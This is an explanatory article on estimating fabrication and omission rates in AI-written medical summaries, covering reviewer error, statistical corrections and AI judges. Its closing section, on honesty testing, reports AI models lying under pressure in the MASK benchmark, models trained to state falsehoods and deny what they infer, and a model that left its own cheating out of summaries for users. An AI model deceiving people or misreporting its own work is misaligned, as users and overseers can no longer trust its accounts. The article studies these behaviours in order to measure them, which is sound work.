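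The assumption can also make a rate too low. Suppose that 3% of summaries contain a fabrication, and that a third of these fabrications are so plausible that no reviewer notices them. Reviewers catch 96% of the others and raise no false alarms. Their real sensitivity is 64%, but a latent class analysis would put it at 96% and the fabrication rate at 2%. The verdicts would not reveal the mistake, because reviewers pass summaries with undetectable fabrications just as they pass clean ones.

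The analysis also finds groups without identifying what their members have in common, so the researchers have to name them. Kobewka's team analysed 480 deaths, each rated by four reviewers, and found that 8.4% belonged to a group they called "possibly preventable". Yet half the time, reviewers gave deaths in this group a preventability score of 25 or less out of 100. The researchers concluded that only a fraction of the deaths in the group would have been preventable. A team that wants to call a group of summaries "fabrication" should likewise read some of them first.

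### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Forster and colleagues also ran the model with one sensitivity and one specificity for all physicians, and got a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.83. The example below uses these figures only to illustrate how reviewer error affects a rate. The physicians were judging what had caused an injury, and reviewers who search a record for fabrications may be much more accurate.

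Suppose 3% of summaries contain a fabrication. The share that one such reviewer flags is:

0.64 × 0.03 + 0.17 × 0.97 = 0.019 + 0.165 = 0.184

The reviewer flags 18% of the summaries, six times the true rate, and only about 10% of the flags are right (0.019 / 0.184). If an evaluator published the raw figure, readers would think nearly one summary in five contained a fabrication.

The bias depends on how common errors are. With these accuracy figures, false alarms and misses balance when 32% of the summaries contain an error. A single reviewer overstates the error rate when it is below 32% and understates it when it is above. An evaluator could therefore overestimate a model's fabrication rate and underestimate its omission rate, even if the reviewers are equally careful in checking for both.

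Agreement among several reviewers is also worth less when errors are rare. If three independent reviewers all flag the same summary, the probability that it really contains a fabrication is:

(0.03 × 0.64³) / (0.03 × 0.64³ + 0.97 × 0.17³) = 0.62

When 46.4% of cases are positive, as in Forster's sample, the same three flags mean a 98% probability that the case is positive. Forster and colleagues say that agreement among three out of three reviewers is enough for 95% certainty. But for an error that occurs in 3% of summaries, that certainty would require flags from five out of five reviewers, and all five would flag only 11% of the real fabrications.

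### Correcting the rate

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, an evaluator can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.184 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.64 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.47 = 3%, the correct rate. The numerator subtracts the false alarms the reviewer would raise if every summary were clean. The denominator adjusts for how well the reviewer tells faulty summaries from clean ones, and it is zero if the reviewer flags both equally often.

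In practice, nobody knows the accuracy figures exactly, and when errors are rare the result is extremely sensitive to the specificity. Forster's estimate of 0.83 has a confidence interval from 0.813 to 0.839, which is very narrow because it rests on 9,570 ratings. Even so, the same flagged rate gives these results:

| Specificity | Corrected fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| 0.813 | −0.6% |
| 0.830 | 3.0% |
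| 0.839 | 4.8% |

A rate below zero is impossible. It means the reviewer flagged fewer summaries than the assumed false alarms alone would produce. The sensitivity matters far less. Raising it from 0.626 to 0.660, the two ends of its interval, lowers the corrected rate only from 3.1% to 2.9%.

Most evaluators would have much less information about specificity than Forster's team. If they estimated it from 100 summaries known to be clean, that alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of nearly eight percentage points. They would need about 6,000 to reduce this error to one point.

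Published examples have the same difficulty. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants had a positive rapid HIV test. The corrected rate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates were negative.

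Some researchers replace a negative error rate with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). This is harmless if readers also see the uncertainty, which that paper estimates by resampling both the main data and the accuracy figures. Readers who see only "0%" could think the evaluator had shown there were no errors.

The accuracy figures must also come from comparable reviewers and material. Forster and colleagues advise against using their own figures to revise earlier estimates of adverse events, because they deliberately recruited physicians with varied backgrounds who had not worked together. If an evaluator measures sensitivity with planted errors that are easier to spot than natural ones, the corrected rate will be too low.

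### Rules for combining reviews

Evaluators more often try to remove mistakes by combining several reviews. The Utah and Colorado study of adverse events found that the rule for combining them can change the rate considerably. The table uses the illustrative reviewers to show why, assuming that they err independently and that 30 of 1,000 summaries contain a fabrication.

| Rule | Summaries counted as faulty | Of these, really faulty | Faulty summaries missed |
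|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 184 | 19 | 11 |
| Any of three reviewers | 444 | 29 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 96 | 21 | 9 |
| All three | 13 | 8 | 22 |
| Two reviewers, and a perfect adjudicator settles disagreements | 54 | 26 | 4 |
| Two reviewers, and a perfect adjudicator checks every flag | 26 | 26 | 4 |

Counting any reviewer's flag finds nearly every fabrication, but false alarms outnumber the real ones. Counting only unanimous flags gives a rate that is too low, and 5 of those 13 flags are still wrong. A majority vote gives a rate between the two, which is still more than three times the true rate. An evaluator can't tell which rule comes closest without already knowing the true rate.

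If the third reviewer is no more accurate than the first two and decides without seeing their reasons, adjudication gives the same results as a majority vote. It saves work because the third reviewer would read only the 288 summaries on which the first two disagreed.

A better adjudicator helps, but even one who is always right leaves the count at 54 if the team consults them only on disagreements. The first two reviewers agree on 40 flags, and 28 of those are false alarms that nobody rechecks. The adjudicator can remove these false alarms by also reading those 40 summaries, which brings the number they read to 328. For fabrications, rechecking the agreed flags is the most useful change a team could make to the usual procedure, because an adjudicator can check a flagged statement by searching the record.

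Adjudication would also make the rate much easier to correct. If a single reviewer reads 1,000 summaries and an adjudicator confirms only the 19 real fabrications, no false alarms remain and specificity is 100%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then reduces to dividing the observed rate by sensitivity, which gives 1.9% / 0.64 = 3%. Estimating that sensitivity from 100 planted fabrications would add a standard error of only about 0.2 points, compared with eight points from estimating specificity on 100 clean summaries. In practice, the adjudicator will make some mistakes.

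Researchers who study hospital deaths have used a similar approach. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, 67 doctors reviewed records. To reduce false alarms, an expert discussed with them every death they thought at all avoidable. These discussions could not catch an avoidable death that the first doctor had judged unavoidable.

### Discussion and confident minorities

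Agreement reached by discussion isn't good evidence that the verdict is right, as the Dutch pairs of physicians showed. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* reports that κ between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.14 to 0.33 at first and from 0.62 to 0.76 after they rated cases again. κ could have risen because one reviewer pointed out a fact in the record or because one gave way to the other.

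A simple majority vote also discards any omission that only one reviewer noticed. The protocol in *How safe are our paediatric emergency departments?* has a sensible safeguard against this. Three physicians independently rate how certain they are that care caused an outcome, on a scale from 1 to 6. If two of them give at least 4, the outcome is an adverse event. If one gives 5 or 6 and the others give less than 4, all three discuss the case and reconsider their scores.

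A team checking summaries could adopt the same rule. If one reviewer was sure the invented pneumonia patient's summary should have mentioned her lung nodule, the other two would have to look at the CT result before outvoting that reviewer. The team should also keep the original scores so it can still report how well the reviewers agreed before the discussion.

### Giving some reviewers more weight

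A vote counts every reviewer equally, but Forster's physicians differed widely in accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a form of latent class analysis that accounts for such differences by estimating a separate table of error rates for each reviewer. They designed it for errors in patient records when the true answer isn't available. It can handle more than two categories, such as "supported", "contradicted" and "not in the record".

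A reviewer's flag is stronger evidence of a fault the more often they flag faulty items compared with clean ones. One of Forster's physicians had a sensitivity of 0.35 and a specificity of 0.983, so a flag was 0.35 / 0.017 ≈ 21 times as likely for a real adverse event as for anything else. Another had a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.50, so the ratio was only 1.4. If 3% of summaries contained a fabrication, a flag from the first physician would raise the probability of one to 39% and a flag from the second to only 4%, but a majority vote would count the two flags equally.

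Estimating separate error rates for positive and negative items can improve the results considerably when reviewers miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates this situation with three annotators per item. A majority vote recovered the correct label 79.4% of the time, as did a vote weighted by each annotator's overall accuracy. The Dawid–Skene model recovered it 88.1% of the time because it estimates the two error rates separately. However, about half of the simulated items were positive, which makes those rates much easier to estimate than they would be for rare fabrications.

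When there are few errors, the model has little data for estimating each reviewer's sensitivity. If 100 summaries contain three fabrications, each estimate depends on three verdicts. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the standard calculation often gives error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are seldom believable. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption about accuracy, equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings by each reviewer in each category, 60% of them correct. This assumption has little effect on a large dataset, but here the eight imaginary verdicts would outweigh the three real ones.

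The model also assumes that every item has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that it therefore treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence. For example, one of Forster's physicians had an estimated sensitivity of 0.056 and specificity of 0.92, meaning that they flagged 5.6% of the supposed adverse events and 8% of the other cases. Under the model, a flag from this physician is slight evidence that there was no adverse event. That is reasonable if the physician was careless, but not if they were applying a stricter definition that others could defend.

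The same could happen to a general practitioner on a panel of hospital specialists. If only the general practitioner flagged missing follow-up plans, the model would estimate a high false-alarm rate for this reviewer and give the flags less weight. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes an extension called NUTMEG that estimates labels separately for different groups of annotators. A simpler precaution is to publish results by profession before combining them.

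### Estimating the omissions nobody found

None of these rules can recover an omission that every reviewer missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) illustrates how much missed errors can lower a measured rate, using an AI judge that catches only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with automated agents. If the judge flags 10% of the conversations, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's sensitivity and on its specificity, which the paper had to assume. If the judge flags none, we learn almost nothing about the true rate.

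Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks. The same method can estimate how many omissions a summary has, with two reviewers' lists of omissions as the two catches.

Suppose two physicians independently check the same set of summaries. One lists 12 omissions and the other lists 10, with four on both lists. The second physician found four of the first one's 12, which suggests a sensitivity of one third. If the second physician's 10 omissions are a third of the total, there are 30:

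12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together, the physicians found 18 different omissions (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 of the estimated 30 remain undiscovered. The estimate is very rough because so few omissions appear on both lists. If the lists had shared five omissions, the estimated total would be 24, and if they had shared three, it would be 40.

The method depends on several assumptions, and omissions in medical summaries strain all of them:

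- Finding an omission must not make the other reviewer more likely to find it too. In practice, some omissions are more obvious than others. Suppose there are really 30, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of 10 obvious ones and a 20% chance of finding each of 20 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer will list 12 and they will share 7.2, which gives an estimate of 20.
- Every entry must be a real omission. False alarms rarely appear on both lists, so they inflate the estimate. If three of the unshared entries on each list turned out to be trivial, the estimate would fall from 30 to 9 × 7 / 4 ≈ 16.
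- Someone must match the entries correctly. If the missing nodule and the missing repeat scan count as two omissions instead of one, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.
- Both reviewers must be looking for the same things in the same records. If one concentrates on medication and the other on follow-up, their lists will hardly overlap, however thorough they are.

Because these errors can push the estimate in either direction, teams should have an adjudicator remove the trivial entries first and then treat the result as a rough guide to how many errors the reviewers missed. Teams that merge two lists of errors, as the San Francisco researchers did, should also publish how many errors were on both lists, since readers can't make the estimate without that number.

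*Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* shows how misleading the estimate can be when the two lists aren't independent. A team of two experts reviewed the records of 25 patients and found 34 adverse drug events. A year later, the same team reviewed the records again, missing two of the original events and finding two new ones. With 34 events on each list and 32 on both, capture–recapture estimates a total of 36, which suggests the team had found almost all of them. But agreement on whether an event had occurred was much higher between the team's two reviews (κ = 0.74) than between different reviewers (κ = 0.24). Much of the overlap probably came from the team's habits, so different reviewers might well have found events that this team missed both times.

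## Using an AI judge when physicians disagree

An AI judge can score a summary in seconds, so it could take over much of the work that panels and adjudicators now do. Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts. When the physicians disagree, the result depends on whose verdict the researchers treat as correct.

Suppose seven physicians check the summary of the invented pneumonia patient, and only two notice that her lung nodule is missing. If an AI judge also flags the omission, researchers who use the majority verdict as the reference standard will record a false alarm, even though the judge was right.

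### Three comparisons with physicians

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had AI judges fill in the PDSQI-9, a nine-item form for rating AI summaries. Each judge received the patient's notes, the summary, the form and the specialty of the physician who would read the summary. OpenAI's o3-mini did best. On 40 test summaries, the median scores from seven o3-mini runs and the median scores from seven physicians had an ICC of 0.818. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of AI judges in healthcare, takes this as a sign that a language model can emulate expert judgement.

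However, the ICC of 0.818 measures the reliability of the average of the judge's and the panel's scores. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the agreement between the judge and the panel as 0.818 / (2 − 0.818) = 0.69, close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677 that the paper also reports.

This ICC also ignores leniency. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, typically scored summaries a point higher than the physicians did. Its ICC of 0.733 was as good as GPT-4o's 0.730, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which does account for leniency, was 0.43, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o. A hospital that used Mixtral to check whether summaries reached a minimum score would pass too many of them. o3-mini was also lenient, but less so, usually matching the physicians' score or exceeding it by a point.

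Croxford's team does not report separate ICCs for "accurate", which should capture fabrications, or "thorough", which should capture omissions. The narrow confidence interval (0.772 to 0.854) suggests that the team pooled about 300 scores across items. If so, some of the agreement may mean only that the judge and the physicians gave higher scores on the same items.

The researchers also replaced one of the seven physicians with o3-mini and saw no significant change in the panel's ICC. This is a weak test because six physicians remain. If physicians' scores correlate at 0.57 with each other but a judge's correlate at only 0.40 with theirs, the swap lowers the panel's ICC only from 0.90 to 0.88.

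Grolleau and colleagues tested their ten-model jury on a narrower question, whether 60 AI summaries contained the three key facts that physicians had chosen for each patient. The reference standard was the majority vote of seven physicians. For summaries by a GPT-4o system, the jury's κ was 0.81, while the average physician's κ against the other six was 0.67. The interval for that difference runs from −0.01 to 0.29. For summaries by a DeepSeek-R1 system, the jury's κ was only 0.02 higher than the average physician's. The jury therefore seems about as good as one physician at this task, and possibly better.

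Physicians had picked the key facts from the original discharge summary, so the key facts could not include anything that summary left out. The jury also looked for statements that contradicted a key fact, but the researchers did not compare those verdicts with the panel's. A fabrication unrelated to the three key facts would go unnoticed.

In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, choosing the better one or calling a tie. The summaries covered health questions, answers and online consultations, not hospital records. All four experts agreed on 19.2% of the pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%, though the abstract describes the 54% as agreement among groups of three. Picking at random from the three possible answers would have produced about 4% and 33%.

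GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the majority of three experts on 47% of the pairs, and the fourth expert did so on 45%. These rates are similar, but the majority verdict was a very weak standard. A panel without a majority counted as a tie, and a judge that always answered "tie" would have matched 48.5% of the four-expert verdicts, compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 51.6%. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with at least one expert on 83% of the pairs, but the experts' answers were so spread out that random answers would have done so on 60% to 76%.

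Chen and colleagues tested hallucinations separately, on 150 summaries, but did not test omissions. They report a sensitivity of 65% for summaries of health questions, but this figure averages the results for hallucinated and clean summaries. Their other published figures imply that the system caught only three of the ten hallucinated summaries. For dialogues, it caught two of the three hallucinated summaries.

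| | Croxford and colleagues | Grolleau and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | o3-mini, median of seven runs | Vote of ten models | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Reference standard | Median of seven physicians | Majority of seven physicians | Majority of three experts |
| Judge's agreement with it | 0.69 (calculated) | κ = 0.81 and 0.75 | 47% |
| One physician's agreement with a similar standard | Not reported | κ = 0.67 and about 0.73 | 45% |
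| Separate test of omissions | No | Only for three facts per patient | No |
| Separate test of fabrications | No | No | Yes, with 13 cases |

A newer study, *CARE*, does report omissions separately. In hospital summaries, GPT-5's omission labels matched clinicians' labels with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.85 between clinicians. For notes of doctor–patient conversations, the figures were 0.66 and 0.72. GPT-5 came close to the clinicians' level of agreement, but it had a human-written summary as a guide to what was important, which a judge checking new summaries would not have.

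### The highest score a judge can get

Even a perfect judge cannot agree perfectly with a noisy standard. As before, treat a physician's score X as the summary's true quality T plus unrelated noise, so that the physician's reliability r is var(T) / var(X). A perfect judge's score is T itself, and its correlation with the physician's score is the covariance of T and X divided by their standard deviations. Because the noise is unrelated to T, the covariance is simply var(T):

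corr(T, X) = var(T) / (sd(T) × sd(X)) = sd(T) / sd(X) = √r

In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, accuracy ratings on the PDSQI-9 have a reliability of 0.79 when averaged over five physicians and about 0.43 for one physician. Even a perfect AI judge could therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.89 with the panel's mean rating and 0.66 with a single physician's rating.

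If an imperfect judge's scores have a correlation of q with true quality, its correlation with the physicians is q√r. A typical physician's q is √0.43 = 0.66, so two physicians correlate at 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.43. The table gives the expected results for judges of different quality:

| Judge's correlation with true quality | Correlation with one physician | Correlation with a five-physician mean |
|---|---|---|
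| 1.00 (perfect) | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 0.66 (like a typical physician) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

A claim that a judge agrees with physicians "as well as they agree with each other" can therefore be misleading. A judge whose correlation of 0.43 is with individual physicians is as good as one of them, but it is clearly worse if the correlation is with the mean of five physicians' ratings. A correlation of 0.59 with individual physicians would indicate a judge much better than a typical physician, even though the number may look mediocre. Readers can tell these cases apart if the study also reports how well one physician does against the same standard.

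The same reasoning can be used to roughly interpret the o3-mini result. One physician's reliability for the whole PDSQI-9 is about 0.57, which implies a reliability of 0.90 for a panel of seven. A single physician's scores should then correlate with the panel's at √0.57 × √0.90 = 0.72. The correlation for o3-mini was 0.69, so it was about as good as one physician, which is useful but not nearly good enough to replace the panel.

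The calculation assumes that the judge and the physicians make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to overlook details in the middle of a long record, their scores will correlate more strongly than the formula accounts for. "True quality" here means only the average score that an unlimited number of similar physicians would give. If they all overlook the lung nodule, a judge that overlooks it too will score better than one that finds it.

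### What a judge adds

The strongest argument for AI judges is cost. o3-mini completed a PDSQI-9 form in 22 seconds for about five cents, while a physician took ten minutes, which Croxford and colleagues price at $50. At o3-mini's rate, a hospital could score every summary instead of a small sample.

A judge can also read more of the record than a physician has time for. One in five patients admitted to hospital has a record about as long as *Moby-Dick* (some 206,000 words). Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take more than 13 hours. But the notes for the 40 test summaries had a median length of about 2,800 words, so the o3-mini result doesn't show how well the judge works on long records.

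Judges may be most useful for directing a reviewer's attention. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, *CARE* reports that clinicians found 50.4% of omissions unaided and 60.3% when a tool based on GPT-5-mini flagged sentences that the summary might have missed. Including the tool's flags raised coverage to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. However, to catch about 90% of the omissions in one set of hospital records, the tool had to flag 62% of the sentences in the notes, so a reviewer would still have to read most of the record.

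AI judges are also fairly consistent. The tool asked GPT-5-mini about every sentence five times, and all five answers matched for 63% to 90% of sentences, depending on the question and the dataset. As *CARE* points out, this measures only the model's agreement with itself, not whether its answers are correct.

### Mistakes that judges share

An AI judge may be the same model that wrote the summary, or may have been trained on much of the same text. Croxford's team looked for favouritism by comparing GPT-4o and Mixtral as judges of summaries from different models, and found no difference in how well they agreed with physicians. GPT-4o judged its own summaries more harshly than Mixtral did, but this is weak evidence against favouritism because Mixtral was lenient in general. Even without favouritism, a model that misreads an ambiguous note when writing a summary may misread it the same way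 when checking the summary, and so miss the error.

The same model often writes summaries and helps evaluate them. In the OmitEHR study by Lin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the summaries and also checked whether they covered each important sentence. In MedFactEval, physicians could start from key facts suggested by models such as GPT-4o, which also wrote half of the summaries used to test the jury.

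Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *CU Researcher Introducing a New Standard for Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization* (Lammert, 2025) quotes Yanjun Gao, who led the development of the PDSQI-9, as calling agreement between two different models "a strong signal of quality". That is true if the models' errors are independent. Two judges that each miss 30% of omissions would then both miss only 9%. If they miss the same omissions, both still miss 30%, and they agree more often than independent judges would.

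Discussion between models can make this worse. In one of Croxford's examples, two o3-mini agents both gave a summary 5 for organisation and settled on that score, while the physicians' median was 3. Working alone, o3-mini flagged a statement out of chronological order and also gave 3.

A judge can also learn reviewers' habits as if they were the truth. OmitEHR, for example, learned what matters from clinicians' summaries of past hospital stays. At least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of its proposed omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that used GPT-5-mini to decide what mattered. This is a real advantage, but clinicians were likely to agree with a model trained on clinicians' choices. If doctors had routinely left incidental lung nodules out of their summaries, the model would learn to treat nodules as unimportant, and reviewers with the same habit would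 not object.

An AI judge's habits may also come from people who are not physicians. On the shorter texts in Chen's study, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with two people without medical training on 64% of pairs and with the experts on 51%. When its choice matched the lay reviewers' rather than the experts', the reason was often fluency or superficial detail. Chen's team suspects that the model learned this preference from lay feedback during training.

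### Right verdict, different reason

An AI judge and a physician can agree that a text is incomplete but disagree about what is missing. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that when a judge and a clinician both rated a chatbot's answer to a patient's question as incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia.

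GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, also did the matching, so the percentages are themselves an AI judge's verdicts. The researchers also compared overall verdicts by measuring the chance that a judge would score a complete answer above an incomplete one, where 0.5 is guessing. On answers that clinicians had reviewed, the three models scored between 0.49 and 0.56. On a second set, GPT-4.1 had decided which answers were complete by applying criteria that clinicians wrote. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on that set, leaving out a circular comparison. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have needed to review at least 90% of all the answers.

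A judge needs medical knowledge to recognize what is missing from an answer to a patient, but can check a summary against the record. The same problem could still arise with summaries. If a judge marked the pneumonia summary incomplete because it omitted the patient's bad night, a study that compared only verdicts would credit the judge with noticing that the nodule was missing.

### Planted omissions

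Planted errors avoid this problem because the evaluator knows which fact is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to list the facts in transcripts of medical consultations and correct clinicians' notes against those lists. They then made copies of the notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered.

The researchers tested eight versions of a judge from OpenAI's GPT family, varying the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of attempts. They measured how often the judge scored a flawed note below its correct twin, counting ties as half:

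| Judge | Added or altered facts | Removed facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-family model, eight versions | 0.79–0.94 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Gemini-family model, two versions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.55–0.68 |

A score of 0.50 is no better than chance. The judges detected false content well but missing content poorly, a difference that a single overall score would hide. The eight GPT versions gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. Asking the judge eight times instead of once helped only slightly.

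Fox and colleagues argue that when a note omits something, the judge has no text to examine. They propose having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. One system built this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that used the same procedure and gave the model more room to reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. These are large improvements, but the single prompt still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. If a tenth of all notes had an omission, about 60% of its flags would be false alarms.

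Performance can also change outside the test set. When the researchers ran that prompt on notes from commercial AI scribes, its original cut-off would have flagged about 44% of the notes that a separate review had found no fault in. A hospital therefore has to set the cut-off using its own summaries.

The study has limits. Its lead author works for Composo, which uses one of the tested judges in its own evaluations. Most of the judges were also allowed little reasoning, and one judge's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 when it was allowed more. Newer models may do better still, so a team should run a similar test on the judge it plans to use.

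Planted omissions also don't establish which facts matter. When two AI models graded the importance of the same details without a written rubric, their κ was only 0.18. With a rubric, two models from different companies reached 0.66 on a larger set. Like reviewers, models seem to find it hard to agree on how important an omission is, and their agreement depends on written rules.

### Spot checks against the record

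Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so a team should also check some of the judge's verdicts on ordinary summaries. The sample must include summaries that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not the errors the judge missed.

A person can look for fabrications by checking randomly chosen statements from the summaries that passed. To find omissions, the person should list every new diagnosis, medication change and follow-up instruction in the record before reading the summary, because someone who reads the summary first may look only for what it mentions.

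The checks need a reasonable sample size. If a team finds no errors in 100 randomly chosen summaries that the judge passed, the true error rate among passed summaries could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Flags are much quicker to check when the judge names the missing fact. In one of Fox's planted cases, the missing fact was an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. A reviewer told only that the note scored 9 out of 10 would have to reread the whole transcript, but one told about the allergy could search it for "clindamycin".

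## What this means for human-judged tests of model honesty

A physician who finds an invented cardiology appointment in a summary can say that the record doesn't support it. Calling the model dishonest takes more evidence, because a statement is dishonest only if the model had the correct information and presented something else as true.

Take the apixaban error. The invented patient's record gives the dose as 5 mg, and there are four possibilities:

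| | Summary gives 5 mg | Summary gives 2.5 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Model took the dose to be 5 mg | Faithful and honest | Unfaithful and dishonest |
| Model took the dose to be 2.5 mg | Faithful but dishonest | Unfaithful but honest |

A reviewer who compares the summary with the record can tell whether the summary is accurate, but not whether it matches what the model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically, defining truthfulness by the real state of the world and honesty by the probabilities the model assigns.

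Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, set aside what the model believes and count outputs as deceptive if they systematically give people false beliefs, whatever the cause. This definition is enough for a hospital deciding whether to use a tool, since half a dose of a blood thinner is just as dangerous whatever caused the error. But Shi and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on the cause. Better training signals may fix a model that makes mistakes, whereas a model that misleads people to achieve something needs limits on its goals.

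### Finding out what a model believed

The best-known attempt to measure honesty separately from accuracy is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a test from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first set the model a task that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. They then ask neutrally about the same fact three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. An AI judge extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent neutral answer, and a wrong neutral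 answer counts as an inaccuracy.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). An evaluator who measured only accuracy would have thought these models more trustworthy.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, and scores have since risen. The highest scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard are about 96%. However, the score is the share of responses that are not lies, so a model also gets credit for evading the question or having no clear belief. According to Scale Labs, such responses make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total. A model that scores 96% may therefore have stated its belief in only 61% to 71% of cases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) adds a normalised score that counts only cases where the model's belief is clear.

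MASK also depends indirectly on human judgement. Ren's team labelled 150 examples by hand to check the AI judge, and its final verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time. An error rate of about one in seven matters little when one model lies twice as often as another, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two models that score 94% and 96%.

It can also be wrong to assume that a model stating a falsehood believes the truth. Researchers have trained models to state falsehoods so that they could test lie detectors. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held a belief contrary to what they said.

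They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning did reveal one. For example, one model reasoned that a user was female, then used feminine endings when translating the user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When the user asked directly, the model denied having any information about their gender.

On these 13 models, three detectors that use a model's internal activity or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They also describe a problem that evaluators of summaries will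 recognise, which is that researchers first need a way to detect the lie before they can prove that a test model is lying.

Another approach is to have the model report on itself. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to give a separate account of its own shortcomings after answering, and it usually admitted misbehaviour in their tests. A confession is useful evidence, but the lack of one could mean that the model did nothing wrong, did not recognise the problem or concealed it.

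### When every sentence is true

Selective omission is the hardest case. Suppose a summary of the pneumonia patient's record said, "She had a chest X-ray and a CT scan, and went home on 7 March." All of this is true, but the next doctor would probably assume the scan had found nothing that needed follow-up.

An evaluator who calls leaving out the nodule dishonest would have to show that the nodule mattered, that the model detected it, and that the model omitted it for some reason other than misjudging its importance. Physicians often disagree about whether such a finding matters. The evaluator also can't assume that the model detected it, since some of the notes in the San Diego trial never reached the model.

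Ren's team deliberately excluded omissions from MASK. Of the 50 tests of deception that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all covered fabrication but only nine covered omission. Three touched on the misleading framing of true statements, but none made it the main subject. Shi and colleagues explain that omission is hard to test because someone must first specify what the model should have said.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects. The researchers compiled more than 1,500 facts relevant to 90 questions, collected ten answers to each question, and had an AI judge record whether each answer mentioned, contradicted or left out each fact. The models sometimes answered correctly, which is evidence that they had the information they usually withheld. But the facts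 came from another model's answers, so the list depends on what that model included as relevant, and an answer can leave out a fact just to be brief.

A researcher can also build a situation in which all the facts are known. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes five such environments, including one where a model sells cars and can conceal things from the buyer. A program can then label deception without human judgement. But a simulated sale is much simpler than a patient's record.

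A model's written reasoning can sometimes supply the missing evidence. Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol often left cheating out of its summaries for users, even though it called that behaviour cheating in its reasoning.

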